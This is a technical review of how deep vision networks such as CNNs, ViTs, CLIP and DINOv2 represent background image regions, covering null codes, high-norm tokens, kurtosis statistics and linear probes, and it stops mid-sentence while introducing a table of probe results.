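# How deep vision networks represent background and uninformative image regions

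## Four ways a network could represent background

A deep vision network turns an image into numbers through many layers, whose weights are learned from example images. The most studied of these networks are classifiers, which score a photograph for every class on a fixed list, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Much of a typical photograph is background, such as sky, grass, a wall or a tabletop, and the network computes activations there just as it does on the labelled object. There are several accounts of what those background activations represent, and they are easy to confuse because quite different representations can produce the same map of activity, one that covers everything in the image except the object.

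### Units, directions, attention and LayerNorm

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small learned filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of responses called a channel. A layer may have hundreds of channels, so at each grid location it holds a vector with one number per channel. A vision transformer (ViT) has a similar layout. It cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and keeps a vector for each one, called a patch token. ViT-B/16, a common test case, divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch token has 768 numbers, which twelve blocks update in turn. Many ViTs also have a CLS token, an extra vector tied to no patch, and compute the class scores from it alone.

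A *unit* is one coordinate of these vectors, and its values across the grid form an activation map. A *direction* is a vector $w$ of length one, and its activation for a token $x$ is the dot product $w \cdot x$. A unit is the special case where $w$ points along a coordinate axis. Researchers study directions because a network may spread a feature over many coordinates.

Each transformer block has two parts. The feed-forward layer processes every token separately: in ViT-B/16 it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result again. Attention moves information between tokens. From each token $x_i$ it computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and then

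$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one for each token $i$, so even a token to which nothing else in the image is relevant distributes a full unit of attention over something.

LayerNorm rescales each token before it enters either part. It subtracts the mean of the token's own coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. One very large coordinate therefore shrinks all the others. For example, if a token has 768 coordinates with a standard deviation of about 1, raising one of them to 100 increases the standard deviation to about 3.7 and shrinks the others to roughly a quarter of their former size after normalization.

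### Background that predicts the class

Background is whatever lies outside the object. A region $R$ is *non-diagnostic* if it barely changes the probability of any class, so $P(\text{class} \mid R) \approx P(\text{class})$. A blank stretch of car door may be non-diagnostic even though it is part of the object, and a runway is background even though it is strong evidence for an aeroplane. A unit that fires on runways is an ordinary feature detector, like one that fires on wings.

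Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) showed that backgrounds carry such hints in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*. They blacked out the labelled bounding boxes in ImageNet photographs and trained AlexNet, an early CNN, on what remained. The network identified the missing object 14.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, though part of this accuracy may come from the black rectangles, which reveal the object's size and proportions. An AlexNet trained on whole images reached only 3.8% on the same test, so a network trained in the normal way uses much less information than the background contains. On an easier version with 127 merged classes, the background-trained network reached 41.7% and human volunteers 18.4%. A region of an activation map that looks empty to a person may therefore still be informative to a network.

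In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much ordinary classifiers rely on the background when the object is visible. They built ImageNet-9, a dataset of nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle, and pasted each foreground onto a background from another image, of either the same class or a random class. Both versions contain the same pasting artefacts, so the difference in accuracy isolates the effect of the class signal in the background. This difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for networks trained on the nine-class data. For 87.5% of foregrounds, they found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class.

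Stronger networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they also depended on it less. *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) tested 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet images with the object painted white. ResNet-18, a small CNN, still classified 0.9% correctly, and a much larger ResNeXt 5.9%. The stronger networks also lost less accuracy when the background was replaced with plain white or a texture. *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern between architectures. With the object's bounding box masked, four ViTs had the correct class among their top five guesses in 28 to 34% of cases, compared with 16 to 20% for four CNNs (normalised figures). The ViTs also did better with the background masked, but that comparison is less clean because a rectangle around the object leaves some background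 visible, such as the grass at an animal's feet.

The best recent figures come from *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), in which Bersch, Tran and Roig removed objects from ImageNet photographs by inpainting, using an image model to fill each hole with plausible surroundings. They showed the 1,137 resulting scenes to 35 CNNs, ViTs and vision-language models. Six representative models named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average. That is more than twice the large ResNeXt's score in 2020, and either the newer models or the lack of a white hole could explain the increase. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, compared with 2.9% for a shuffled baseline. BEiT, a transformer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had the highest background-only scores, so attention can't fully explain the gap that Ghiasi and colleagues saw.

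Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects onto these scenes, varying the distance between the object's class and the background's class. They calculated this distance from the weights that ten trained classifiers assign to the classes. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the most distant pairings than for the closest, and it tended to fall with distance in all 35 models. Distances from WordNet, a database of word meanings, gave differently shaped curves. A minority of backgrounds, more often human-made settings than nature scenes, helped more as the mismatch grew.

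They also report that a cut-out object on a neutral background costs 12 to 16 points compared with the original photograph. Some of that may be the price of cutting out rather than of lost context. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and compared each combination with the same object on flat grey. Averaged over 20 classifiers, hardly any background helped: the largest gain was 1.3 points, for trains in front of buildings. (Li's classifiers chose among only eight labels, which leaves less for context to do.)

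Li's results show very clearly that whether a background is informative depends on the object. Accuracy on aeroplanes dropped by 51 points when the background was buildings and by 4 when it was clouds. For dogs, none of the eight backgrounds changed accuracy by more than about 2 points. Li also fixed the most damaging assignment of backgrounds to objects and tested it on other classifiers and new photographs. Mean accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random assignments, though aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea account for most of the loss. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports a similar pattern for variants of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. On 33,000 images with varied backgrounds, the classes that depended heavily on background in one variant mostly did so in the others.

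In CLIP-type models, the embedding, the single vector that summarises the image, also appears to retain information about the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) compared the embedding of a composite image with the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background, and found a cosine similarity of 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for the related SigLIP 2. This score alone is weak evidence, because an encoder that ignored the background entirely would still score $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, where $c$ is the cosine between the object's and the background's embeddings. For $c = 0.5$, that is 0.87. The paper's accuracy figures are more direct evidence. On Waterbirds, a test that mixes land and water birds with land and water scenes, CLIP without further training averages 74.5% but gets only 51.3% on its worst combination of bird and scene.

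### The candidates and what each predicts

So some of the activity off the object must come from detectors of background content. Ghiasi and colleagues found individual detectors in ViT-B/16 by generating images that maximise a unit's activation and then finding the photographs that activate it most. For one unit in the fifth layer, the generated image looked like gravel, and the top photograph showed a lizard on a pebbly road, with the unit active on the pebbles but not on the lizard. A unit in the sixth layer responded to grass together with snow and was inactive on every patch that contained part of a wolf. The generated images suggest that these units are texture detectors. However, the study did not test this by replacing the gravel with sand or removing the wolf, and the activation maps alone would fit other interpretations.

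A *null code* is a single sparse activation pattern, nearly identical across images, that appears at locations carrying little information about the object. Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues proposed it in *A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks*. An *off-object concept* is a learned direction that is active on tokens outside an object, but only when that object is in the image. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes examples in DINO, a ViT trained without labels. In an *encoded absence*, adding a feature to the input lowers a unit's activation, so the unit is more active when the feature is absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues study this in *What is Missing?* (2026).

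The definitions lead to different predictions under three edits to the image. The entries below are deductions, not results.

| Candidate | Background texture changes, equally uninformative | Object removed, background kept | Rival object's feature inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of background content | Activation changes with the texture | Stays on the remaining background | No change, unless the insert covers the texture |
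| Null code | Same pattern persists | Persists, and may spread into the filled area | Disappears under the insert, persists elsewhere |
| Off-object concept | Little change | Vanishes | Stays while the original object is visible |
| Encoded absence | No change, unless the old texture was exciting the unit | Falls if the object was exciting the unit | Falls, if this is the feature whose absence the unit encodes |

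The rows can overlap. For example, a grass detector that a dog's snout inhibits both responds to background content and encodes the absence of a snout.

In practice, none of the edits changes only what it is meant to change. Attention lets a change in one patch affect every other token, so "no change" has to mean no more change than a comparable harmless edit produces. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) provides a usable example of such a comparison for the texture column. It uses 23,176 composites, keeps the bird and its position and size fixed, and compares switching to the other type of background with switching to another scene of the same type. In three CLIP-style models, the lead of the originally predicted class shifted 1.4 to 1.7 times as much when the background type changed as when only the scene did. Without the same-type swaps, the whole shift would look like an effect of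 background type. For pasted objects, Li used a different control, which was to paste each object back onto its own surroundings and exclude any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800.

### Why silence on the object is not enough

Suppose a unit is active all over the grass and exactly zero on the wolf. It is tempting to conclude that the unit signals "no wolf here". But consider two units at a location whose input contains an amount $g$ of grass and an amount $s$ of snout, where ReLU is the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

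$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(g), \qquad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(g - 2s).$$

Both units output 1 on plain grass ($g=1, s=0$) and 0 on the wolf's face ($g=0, s=1$), so their activation maps are identical. But the snout has no effect on the first unit, which outputs 0 on the face only because there is no grass there. If a snout appears while grass is still in view ($g=1, s=1$), $a_1$ stays at 1 and $a_2$ drops to 0. The units also differ on the wolf's face before the ReLU, where the first has a value of 0 and the second −2, but recordings made after the ReLU don't show this difference.

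Hesse and colleagues raise this objection against an earlier method, by Mu and Andreas, that labels units with logical formulas such as "grass and not dog". The method picks the formula whose region best overlaps the unit's activation map, so "not dog" means only that the unit's activation and the dog do not overlap. To test whether the excluded concept suppresses activation, Hesse and colleagues inserted a patch of it in a corner of the 100 images that most activated each channel. In the CNN VGG19, mean activation was 2.51 with this patch and 2.53 with a random one. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with either patch. These exclusions, at least, did not identify what inhibited the units.

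Even a real drop would show only that the unit responds to the missing feature, not that the classifier's output depends on that response. Networks can represent much about backgrounds without using it. Loke, Seijdel and colleagues (2023), in *Human visual cortex and DCNNs care about object background*, found that the early layers of four CNNs separated images by background far more than by object category. Networks with random, untrained weights also separated objects with a background from objects without one, even though they had not learned to use any information. Showing that a network uses a unit's response requires changing the unit's activation and measuring the effect on the output.

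## Finding a shared code in background regions from activation statistics

The null code is the easiest of the four candidates to search for because it is defined as one recurring sparse pattern. If a network uses this code, some of its activation vectors should have a few very large entries, differ clearly from the other vectors, and match across images. Researchers can check for these properties in a pretrained network without labels or edited images, as Robinson and colleagues did for four networks.

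### The procedure

The search works on any network that keeps one vector per location.

1. Run a set of images through the network and store the vector at every location after every layer. With ViT-B/16, 24 images give 24 × 196 × 12 = 56,448 vectors. Leave out the CLS token, which has no location.
2. Compute the norm and the kurtosis of each vector.
3. Plot both measures layer by layer and look for two separate groups.
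4. Put the sparse group back on the image grid and see where its members lie.
5. Take the sparsest vector from each image and correlate every pair. If the correlations are high, average these vectors, treat the mean as the code, and compare all the other vectors with it.
6. Compute the first principal component of each layer's vectors, which is the direction along which they vary most, and take its cosine similarity with the code.

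The norm is the vector's length, $\lVert x \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_d x_d^2}$. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, in this case the distribution of the $D$ entries of a single vector. *From Attention to Activation* (2024), a study of outliers in language models, defines it as

$$\kappa(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d}(x_d-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d}(x_d-\mu)^2\right)^2},$$

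where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries. The fourth power gives large deviations far more weight than the square does, so the ratio rises when a few entries account for most of the vector's length.

Take a vector of 768 entries, with one at 100 and the other 767 divided evenly between +1 and −1. Its mean is about 0.13. The squared deviations add up to about 10,750, so the variance is 14.0. The fourth powers add up to about 99.5 million, almost all of it from the one large entry, and their average is about 129,500. Dividing by 14.0² gives a kurtosis of about 660. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and 768 random draws from one rarely miss that by more than half a point. The highest possible value for 768 entries is 766. With ten entries at ±100 instead of one, the kurtosis drops to about 75, so 768 divided by the kurtosis is a rough count of the large entries. (Robinson and colleagues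 put a Gaussian at 0, which implies that they subtract 3.)

A vector can have a large norm without high kurtosis, because multiplying a vector by ten multiplies its norm by ten and leaves its kurtosis unchanged. For example, a vector whose entries are all ±10 has a kurtosis of 1 but a norm of 277, compared with 104 for the spiked vector. A search by norm alone can therefore find vectors that have no sparse pattern.

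A percentile cutoff always labels some tokens as outliers, even in a network that has none. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) used such a cutoff on 5,000 ImageNet images, labelling the longest 2% of each network's output tokens as outliers. In networks that have *high-norm tokens*, patch tokens far longer than the others, this method finds most of them. But DINOv2-S, the smallest model in a family of ViTs trained without labels, has no visible outliers in its maps of token norms. Its longest 2% lay in the less uniform parts of the image, whereas the same cutoff selected tokens in the more uniform parts for the largest model in the family. A histogram of token norms would have shown that DINOv2-S has no separate group of outliers.

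In DINOv2-giant, the largest DINOv2 model, *SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024) measured an average norm of 434.0 for the high-norm tokens and 57.6 for the rest, across 500 ImageNet images.

### Robinson and colleagues' results

The images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. The most detailed analysis was of the CLIP version of ViT-B/16, where the trends in 500 images matched those in the first 24. The analysis of the other three networks used only those 24 images.

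| Network | Type | Images | Mean correlation between the images' sparsest vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CLIP | ViT-B/16 with CLIP training | 500 | 0.996 |
| CCT-14/7×2 | Compact transformer that cuts up the image with convolutions | 24 | 0.979 |
| ViT-B/16 | Original version, trained on ImageNet labels | 24 | 0.927 |
| ConvNeXt | CNN redesigned to resemble a transformer | 24 | High, without a stated mean |

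Five observations held in every network. First, very sparse vectors appear abruptly at an intermediate depth. Second, the distribution of kurtosis is bimodal. Third, the sparse vectors stay at the same locations in later layers, and these locations look like background or uniform texture. Fourth, the sparsest vectors of different images have nearly the same pattern. Fifth, the other highly sparse vectors resemble that pattern too. The fifth observation matters because a network with two different codes, one always slightly sparser than the other, would produce the fourth observation but not the fifth.

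Finding a very large entry in the same position three layers later carries less weight than some of the other observations, because it is expected by default. Each transformer block adds its output to the token instead of replacing the token, and ConvNeXt's blocks work the same way, so a very large entry remains unless a later block cancels it.

"Nearly identical" may apply only to the few largest coordinates, and the remaining several hundred could still differ with the image. For example, suppose two vectors both have an entry of 100 at the same coordinate, and their other 767 entries are each independently 1 or −1 at random. Their correlation is about 0.93, the same as the figure for ViT-B/16. Reaching ViT-CLIP's 0.996 this way would take a shared entry about 440 times the size of the others. Recomputing the correlations without the largest coordinates would show how far the match extends.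 The result would also bear on what these tokens contain, which probes can test.

Pooling the layers can also be misleading. In ViT-CLIP, the two humps appear within individual layers once the code has emerged, so at a given depth a token either has the pattern or doesn't. In ConvNeXt, each block has only one hump, so the two humps in the pooled histogram must come from differences between blocks, with sparser vectors in the late blocks than in the early ones. Within a block, ConvNeXt's locations form a continuum, so any cutoff between "null" and "not null" is the investigator's choice.

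Within each layer of ViT-CLIP, longer tokens tend to be sparser, which suggests that its sparse tokens are the high-norm tokens reported in other studies. This relation is weaker in ConvNeXt. The analysis excludes the first and last layers of ViT-B/16 and CCT.

Wang and colleagues provide independent support for the fourth observation, the shared pattern, in DINOv2-giant, a network that Robinson and colleagues did not test. They found an average angle of 3.1 degrees between high-norm tokens of the same image. When they averaged these tokens within each image and compared the averages across 500 images, the mean angle was 5.5 degrees, a cosine similarity of about 0.995. By comparison, two arbitrary patch tokens from one image are on average 72.8 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.3. Wang and colleagues used twenty times as many images as Robinson and colleagues used for three of their four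 networks.

According to *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025), the direction of DINOv2's high-norm tokens varies from layer to layer, while in each language model tested, the direction was the same at every layer and for every text. ViT-CLIP is closer to the language models, since its sparse vectors resemble one code across all layers. In an unfamiliar network, computing a separate code for each layer and then comparing them is safer than averaging over layers, which could mix several codes into a pattern that no layer contains.

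### Why the code matches the first principal component

For the sixth step, Robinson and colleagues used 500 images for all four networks. The cosine similarity between the code and the first principal component was high in most layers after the code emerged. In a conference abstract, *Sparse null codes emerge and dominate representations in deep neural network vision*, Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues (2024) also describe the code and the first principal component as approximately equal in the middle and later layers of every model.

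The match follows almost automatically from a code that is long and shared. Let a fraction $p$ of the locations carry the code $c$, and let the others have little activity in that direction. Then

$$\text{variance along } c \;\approx\; p(1-p)\,\lVert c \rVert^2 .$$

If 2% of DINOv2-giant's tokens are high-norm, the code's variance is about 0.02 × 0.98 × 434² ≈ 3,700. All the other tokens together contribute at most about 0.98 × 57.6² ≈ 3,250, spread over more than a thousand directions. That small share of tokens would be enough to give the code more variance than everything else in the layer combined. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes the same effect as one dominant singular value in the matrix of hidden vectors, which appears when one token's norm dominates. A code that covers half the image, as ConvNeXt's may, can dominate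 the variance with a much smaller norm, because $p(1-p)$ is largest at one half.

Any long vector that recurs at many locations would dominate the first principal component, whatever it represented, so the match between the code and that component is not separate evidence that the code means "nothing here". The match does let an investigator begin at the sixth step, project all vectors onto the first component and see whether the histogram splits in two. It is also a reason for caution in studies that compare networks with each other or with brains, because many of their similarity measures depend heavily on the leading components.

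### Reading the code from the weights

If a pattern is the same in every image, the network's weights must determine it. Robinson and colleagues therefore measured the cosine similarity between the code and every weight vector that each part of a layer uses to read from or write to a token. They repeated this with five shuffled versions of the code. Shuffling puts the entries in a random order, which keeps the code equally sparse but moves its large entries to the wrong coordinates.

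In ViT-CLIP, the query and key weights aligned with the code more strongly than the value weights did. Since queries and keys set the attention weights, the code probably has more to do with directing attention than with passing on content. The alignments were both positive and negative, so it is harder to tell how the code directs attention. The alignment of the input weights grew toward the last layers, and in the feed-forward layers it was weak early on.

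Output weights in both attention and the feed-forward layers wrote the code over several consecutive layers, which suggests that it doesn't come from a single unusual weight. In ViT-CLIP's feed-forward layers, a few hidden neurons had output vectors especially close to the code and could produce most of it. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found that, across 1,000 ImageNet images, high-norm tokens appeared after feed-forward layers, not after attention. These few neurons are therefore the natural target for an intervention.

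Cosine similarity with a weight vector only roughly indicates that vector's effect. If LayerNorm's learned scale is small at the code's largest coordinate, it could offset a large weight there. Repeat analyses could account for this by multiplying the input weights by that scale before computing the similarity.

Wang and colleagues went further and predicted the direction of DINOv2-giant's high-norm tokens without running a single image. Their starting point was the power method, a standard procedure in which repeated multiplication by the same matrix turns almost any vector toward the matrix's leading eigenvector. If each layer were roughly a matrix, forty of them in a row might do something similar to a token. To get such matrices, they imagined an input with only one token. Attention then has nothing to choose between, and its softmax weight is always 1, which leaves a linear map. They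 ignored the division in LayerNorm and replaced each feed-forward layer's nonlinear part with the best linear fit to 100,000 random inputs. This gave one matrix $E_i$ per layer, including the path that carries the token forward unchanged. They then multiplied the matrices up to layer $i$,

$$G_i = E_i E_{i-1} \cdots E_0 ,$$

and took the leading left singular vector of $G_i$, the output direction that the product stretches most.

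High-norm tokens become evident in this network only from layer 15 of 40. The predicted direction was very close to the one measured on images after layer 20, but less close between layers 15 and 19. When Wang and colleagues capped the singular values of all the linear layers, the high-norm tokens became less prominent. This is good evidence that the shared pattern is built into the weights. But the theory considers only one token, so it can't distinguish foreground from background or explain which patches end up with the pattern.

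### ConvNeXt's null channel

ConvNeXt is the only convolutional network in the study, and its code looks the most like a map of the background. The network has four stages with grids of different sizes. Robinson and colleagues analysed the third stage, which contains 27 of the 36 blocks and has a 14 × 14 grid, the same size as ViT-B/16's.

The code emerges around block 9 of 27. By eye, it covers all of the background, whereas in the transformers it occupies fewer locations. It also sits mostly in one channel, which the authors call the null channel. In this network, one can therefore study the code by plotting, probing or zeroing that channel.

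A large value in the null channel doesn't necessarily dominate what a block computes. Each ConvNeXt block first applies a separate 7 × 7 filter to each channel, which mixes the value at each location with those of its neighbours. The study compared the null channel with the 90% of channels that contribute least to the code. The null channel's filters became sharply focused on the central location only in about the last three blocks, which were also the only blocks where its activation after filtering was higher than that of any other channel. For some fifteen blocks before that, the code was present but did not dominate the filtered input. This may be because a filter with both positive and negative weights responds weakly to a channel that is constant over a wide area, while a filter focused on its centre passes the value through. The study did not test this explanation, but its results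 suggest that ablating the null channel at block 12 could have quite different effects from ablating it at block 26.

ConvNeXt's output weights were skewed towards the null channel across blocks, as in ViT-CLIP. However, ConvNeXt lacked the small set of distinctive output vectors found in ViT-CLIP's feed-forward layers, so its code may not come from a small group of neurons.

It is doubtful that the background codes in ViT-CLIP and ConvNeXt are the same phenomenon. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations, which are single huge values at very few tokens, from outlier features, which are coordinates that are large at many tokens. It counts a coordinate as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeds 6.0 at more than 6% of tokens and in more than a quarter of the layers, for over 90 of 100 texts. The language model LLaMA2-7B had 10 outlier features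 and its 13-billion-parameter version had 25, and none of these coordinates had massive activations. ViT-CLIP's code resembles massive activations because its high-norm tokens are rare. ConvNeXt's channel is closer to an outlier feature because it is large over entire backgrounds, although it is inactive on the object.

### Older convolutional networks

Robinson and colleagues did not test a ResNet, the older type of CNN that ConvNeXt is based on. The closest evidence comes from *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* by Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), who studied why many consecutive layers in very large ResNets have almost the same representation. They trained networks of up to 224 layers on small datasets, such as CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes.

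A small group of images caused the similarity between layers. When Nguyen and colleagues projected each image's activations onto the first principal component, most projections were small, but a few were orders of magnitude larger than the median. The images with large projections also had unusually long activation vectors that pointed in similar directions. Removing the 10% most extreme images eliminated the similarity between layers in all three training runs they examined, and in one run removing 1% was enough. Smaller ResNets trained on the same data showed neither the extreme activations nor the similarity between layers.

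Long vectors, a shared direction, two humps and a dominant first component are nearly the full signature of a null code. The extreme images also had plain backgrounds, but the effect depended on the background's colour. In one ResNet-164, all the extreme images had blue backgrounds, while in an identical network trained from a different random start they had white ones. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this with images of a single solid colour. Solid blue excited the first network more than the photographs did, and solid white excited it much less. In the second network, the pattern was reversed. Solid green had no strong effect on either network.

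This is probably the most useful result for judging the null code, because it shows that the statistics alone can't establish that a code is null. A blue image and a green one give a classifier equally little information about which object is present, so a null code should appear for both. These ResNets had instead learned to respond to a particular background colour, which makes the response a detector of background content with an extreme output. Random colour changes during training weakened the effect. Penalizing any first component that explained more than 20% of a layer's variance removed it without hurting accuracy.

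The comparison is limited because Nguyen and colleagues measured one vector per image, covering the whole layer, so their result does not show whether the extreme values occur at background locations. They also chose networks that were large for their training data, so an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet may behave differently. The six steps would apply directly to ResNet-50's third stage, which also has a 14 × 14 grid, but the baseline would need adjusting because ReLU alone raises the kurtosis of a Gaussian vector from 3 to about 5.4.

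### How well "null" fits

Robinson and colleagues give two reasons for the name. The code appears at locations that look like background. It also appears in every image at many different positions, from which they conclude that it does not depend on specific features.

They judged the locations by inspection, without counting. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues showed that people are poor judges of what information a network can get from a background. COCO photographs often contain several objects, and neither ImageNet's class list nor CLIP's captions define a single right answer for such scenes, so "uninformative about the object class" has no precise meaning here.

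The second ground is weaker than it sounds, because skies, walls and lawns all tend to be smooth and low in contrast, despite their different content. An ordinary feature detector for smoothness would also be active in every image and at many positions. Robinson and colleagues themselves mention large homogeneous patches of texture among the places where the code appears.

For most of the networks, the sample was 24 images. These give 276 pairs to correlate, which is enough to show that a pattern repeats, but they are weak evidence for where in an image it appears. Although each layer provides 24 × 196 = 4,704 locations, they come from only 24 scenes, and neighbouring patches of the same sky are hardly independent observations.

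The study also did not remove or alter the code in any network, so it does not show whether the outputs depend on it. Based on the weight analysis, later layers probably respond to the code, and the study describes how the code could mask other features through LayerNorm.

Finally, an indicator of uninformative regions can mark informative tokens or miss uninformative ones. In the transformers, many background patches don't carry the code, so an unmarked token could still show blank wall even if every marked token were uninformative.

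### What a test with object masks would need

COCO's object outlines make it fairly easy to count how often the code marks background. An investigator would fix the kurtosis threshold on one set of images and apply it to another, then measure the share of each patch's area inside an outline and drop the patches that straddle a boundary. The count should give both the share of marked patches that are background and the share of background patches that are marked. The first figure should be compared with a base rate, because if 90% of all patches are background, a code placed at random will also score 90%. Objects also tend to be near the centre of a photograph, so a code that favoured the photograph's edges would beat the base rate. Scoring each image's code against the outlines from other images would reveal this. Error bars should be calculated across images, not patches.

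Outlines alone can't separate the possible meanings, since they only divide object from background. The following deductions show which patches would.

| Patch | If the code marks smoothness | If it marks background | If it marks a lack of class evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky behind a dog | Present | Present | Present |
| Blank panel of a car door | Present | Absent | Present |
| Gravel beside a dog | Absent | Present | Present |
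| Bare runway under an aeroplane | Present | Present | Absent |

The last column requires an extra measurement, such as how much the class probabilities change when the region is hidden. Hiding a single patch is rarely enough, because its neighbours usually provide the same evidence.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, come closest to the mask test. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, in which a language model reads patch tokens from a vision encoder. Some of these tokens become *attention sinks*, which receive much of the attention whatever the text is about. To find them, they divided a token's value at two fixed coordinates by the root mean square of all its entries, and set the threshold at 20. (The vector with one entry at 100 would score about 27.) On COCO, 93.7% of the sinks were on background, only slightly more than the 90.5% of all image tokens that were. On Pascal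 VOC, another set of photographs with outlined objects, the figures were 90.5% and 82.9%.

On COCO, sinks fell on objects about two thirds as often as tokens in general did, and on VOC a little over half as often. This bias towards background is real but mild, and almost one sink in ten on VOC was on an object. COCO's outlines cover only 80 kinds of object, so some of the "background" will have been unlabelled objects.

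The result does not directly apply to the null code in a vision encoder. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that most of the encoder's high-norm tokens do not become sinks in the language model. The language model's sinks do resemble each other across images, with a similarity above 0.95 even before the first layer.

### Checks on other architectures

For vision encoders themselves, the best counts concern how closely patches resemble their neighbours. While trying to reproduce Darcet and colleagues' work on high-norm tokens, Baxevanakis and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours just after the network had turned the patches into vectors, before any block could alter them. In DINOv2-giant, high-norm tokens were about 2.5 times as likely as other tokens to come from patches that resembled their neighbours and so had little information of their own. Two smaller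 transformers, DeiT3-M (trained on labels) and OpenCLIP-B (trained on captions), showed a similar pattern. These results quantify what Robinson and colleagues saw by eye, but a patch that resembles its neighbours may be background, such as sky, or part of an object, such as a car door, and the analysis used no object outlines to tell them apart.

The same study found that small networks can have many high-norm tokens. OpenCLIP-B has at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. Darcet and colleagues had linked these tokens to models with more than 300 million parameters. Robinson and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16, which has fewer than 100 million, are further evidence against a strict size limit.

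The link between high-norm tokens and smooth regions was weak or absent in hierarchical transformers, which process the image at several resolutions or within local windows. PVT, which shrinks its grid in stages, had two clearly separate groups of token norms at every model size except the smallest. But in the version that Baxevanakis and colleagues analysed further, patches from both groups had almost no similarity to their neighbours. In Swin, which restricts attention to windows, the high-norm tokens clustered on meaningful parts of the image, and their patches were only slightly more uniform than the rest. A second group in the histogram of token norms therefore did not identify background in either architecture.

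## Probing what background tokens contain

Norm, kurtosis and correlation describe the shape of a marked background token, but they don't measure what information it contains, such as where its patch was, what the patch looked like or what the whole photograph shows. Researchers test for this information with linear probes. They freeze the network, store its tokens for many images, train a linear map from one token to the quantity they want to predict, and score the map on new images. Most of this work concerns high-norm tokens. Its best-known result is that a probe can often predict the class of the whole image from the token of a blank background patch, which seems to conflict with the null code.

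### How the probes work

Each probe computes $\hat{y} = Wx + b$ from a token $x$, and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. A position probe gives one score per grid cell. Its results are the share of predictions that match the correct cell and the average distance from it, in cells. A pixel probe predicts the colour values of the token's own patch, which are 588 numbers for a patch of 14 × 14 pixels. A class probe predicts an image's label from one token chosen from that image.

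The position and pixel probes measure what a token has kept of its own patch, while the class probe mostly measures what attention has brought in from other tokens. The background provides some evidence of an object's class, but Bersch and colleagues' six networks identified only about 13% of the removed objects from the background alone. If a probe can predict the right class from a background token 70% of the time, that token almost certainly contains information from the object.

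The choice of comparison token matters as much as the choice of probe. Attention spreads information over the whole grid, so a probe can predict the class fairly often even from an ordinary patch token picked at random. A central patch is a harder comparison because it usually lies on the object. The CLS token gives a practical upper bound. The best control for a claim about background would be an unmarked token from an equally smooth patch.

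The norm threshold must be set separately for each network. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) used cutoffs ranging from 60 for one CLIP model to 1,000 for DeiT3-L. Sometimes the exact value hardly matters, as in the vision encoder of LLaVA-7B, where *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that most tokens had a norm below 60 and only three to five per image exceeded 100.

Probe results also depend on whether the investigator trains one probe for all tokens or a separate probe for each kind. If high-norm tokens make up 2% of the training data, a shared probe mostly fits the other 98%. A poor score on the high-norm tokens may then mean only that they encode the same information differently.

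### High-norm tokens in DINOv2

This line of work began with *Vision Transformers Need Registers* by Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023). They had noticed that a method for finding objects without labels worked well with DINO but badly with its successor, DINOv2. In DINOv2-giant, the distribution of output token norms has two peaks. Most norms are below 100, but 2.37% exceed 150, a cutoff the researchers chose by hand. These high-norm tokens appear only after the first third of training. They occurred in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, and in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III even at the smaller "base" size, but not in the original DINO.

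These high-norm tokens tend to occur in patches that resemble their neighbours. They are also more common near the image border, where photographs tend to show background. Where they appear also depends on grid position, not just on patch content. At some positions, more than 20% of tokens were high-norm, and these positions formed vertical stripes. Darcet and colleagues linked the stripes to how DINOv2's training code resized its position embeddings, the learned vectors that encode each token's place in the grid. Changing the resizing method removed the stripes.

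The local probes did worse on high-norm tokens. They found the exact position of 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of high-norm ones, with average misses of 0.79 and 5.09 cells. The pixel error rose from 18.4 to 25.2. The class probe did better on high-norm tokens than on ordinary ones in all 14 datasets tested, of which five show the range:

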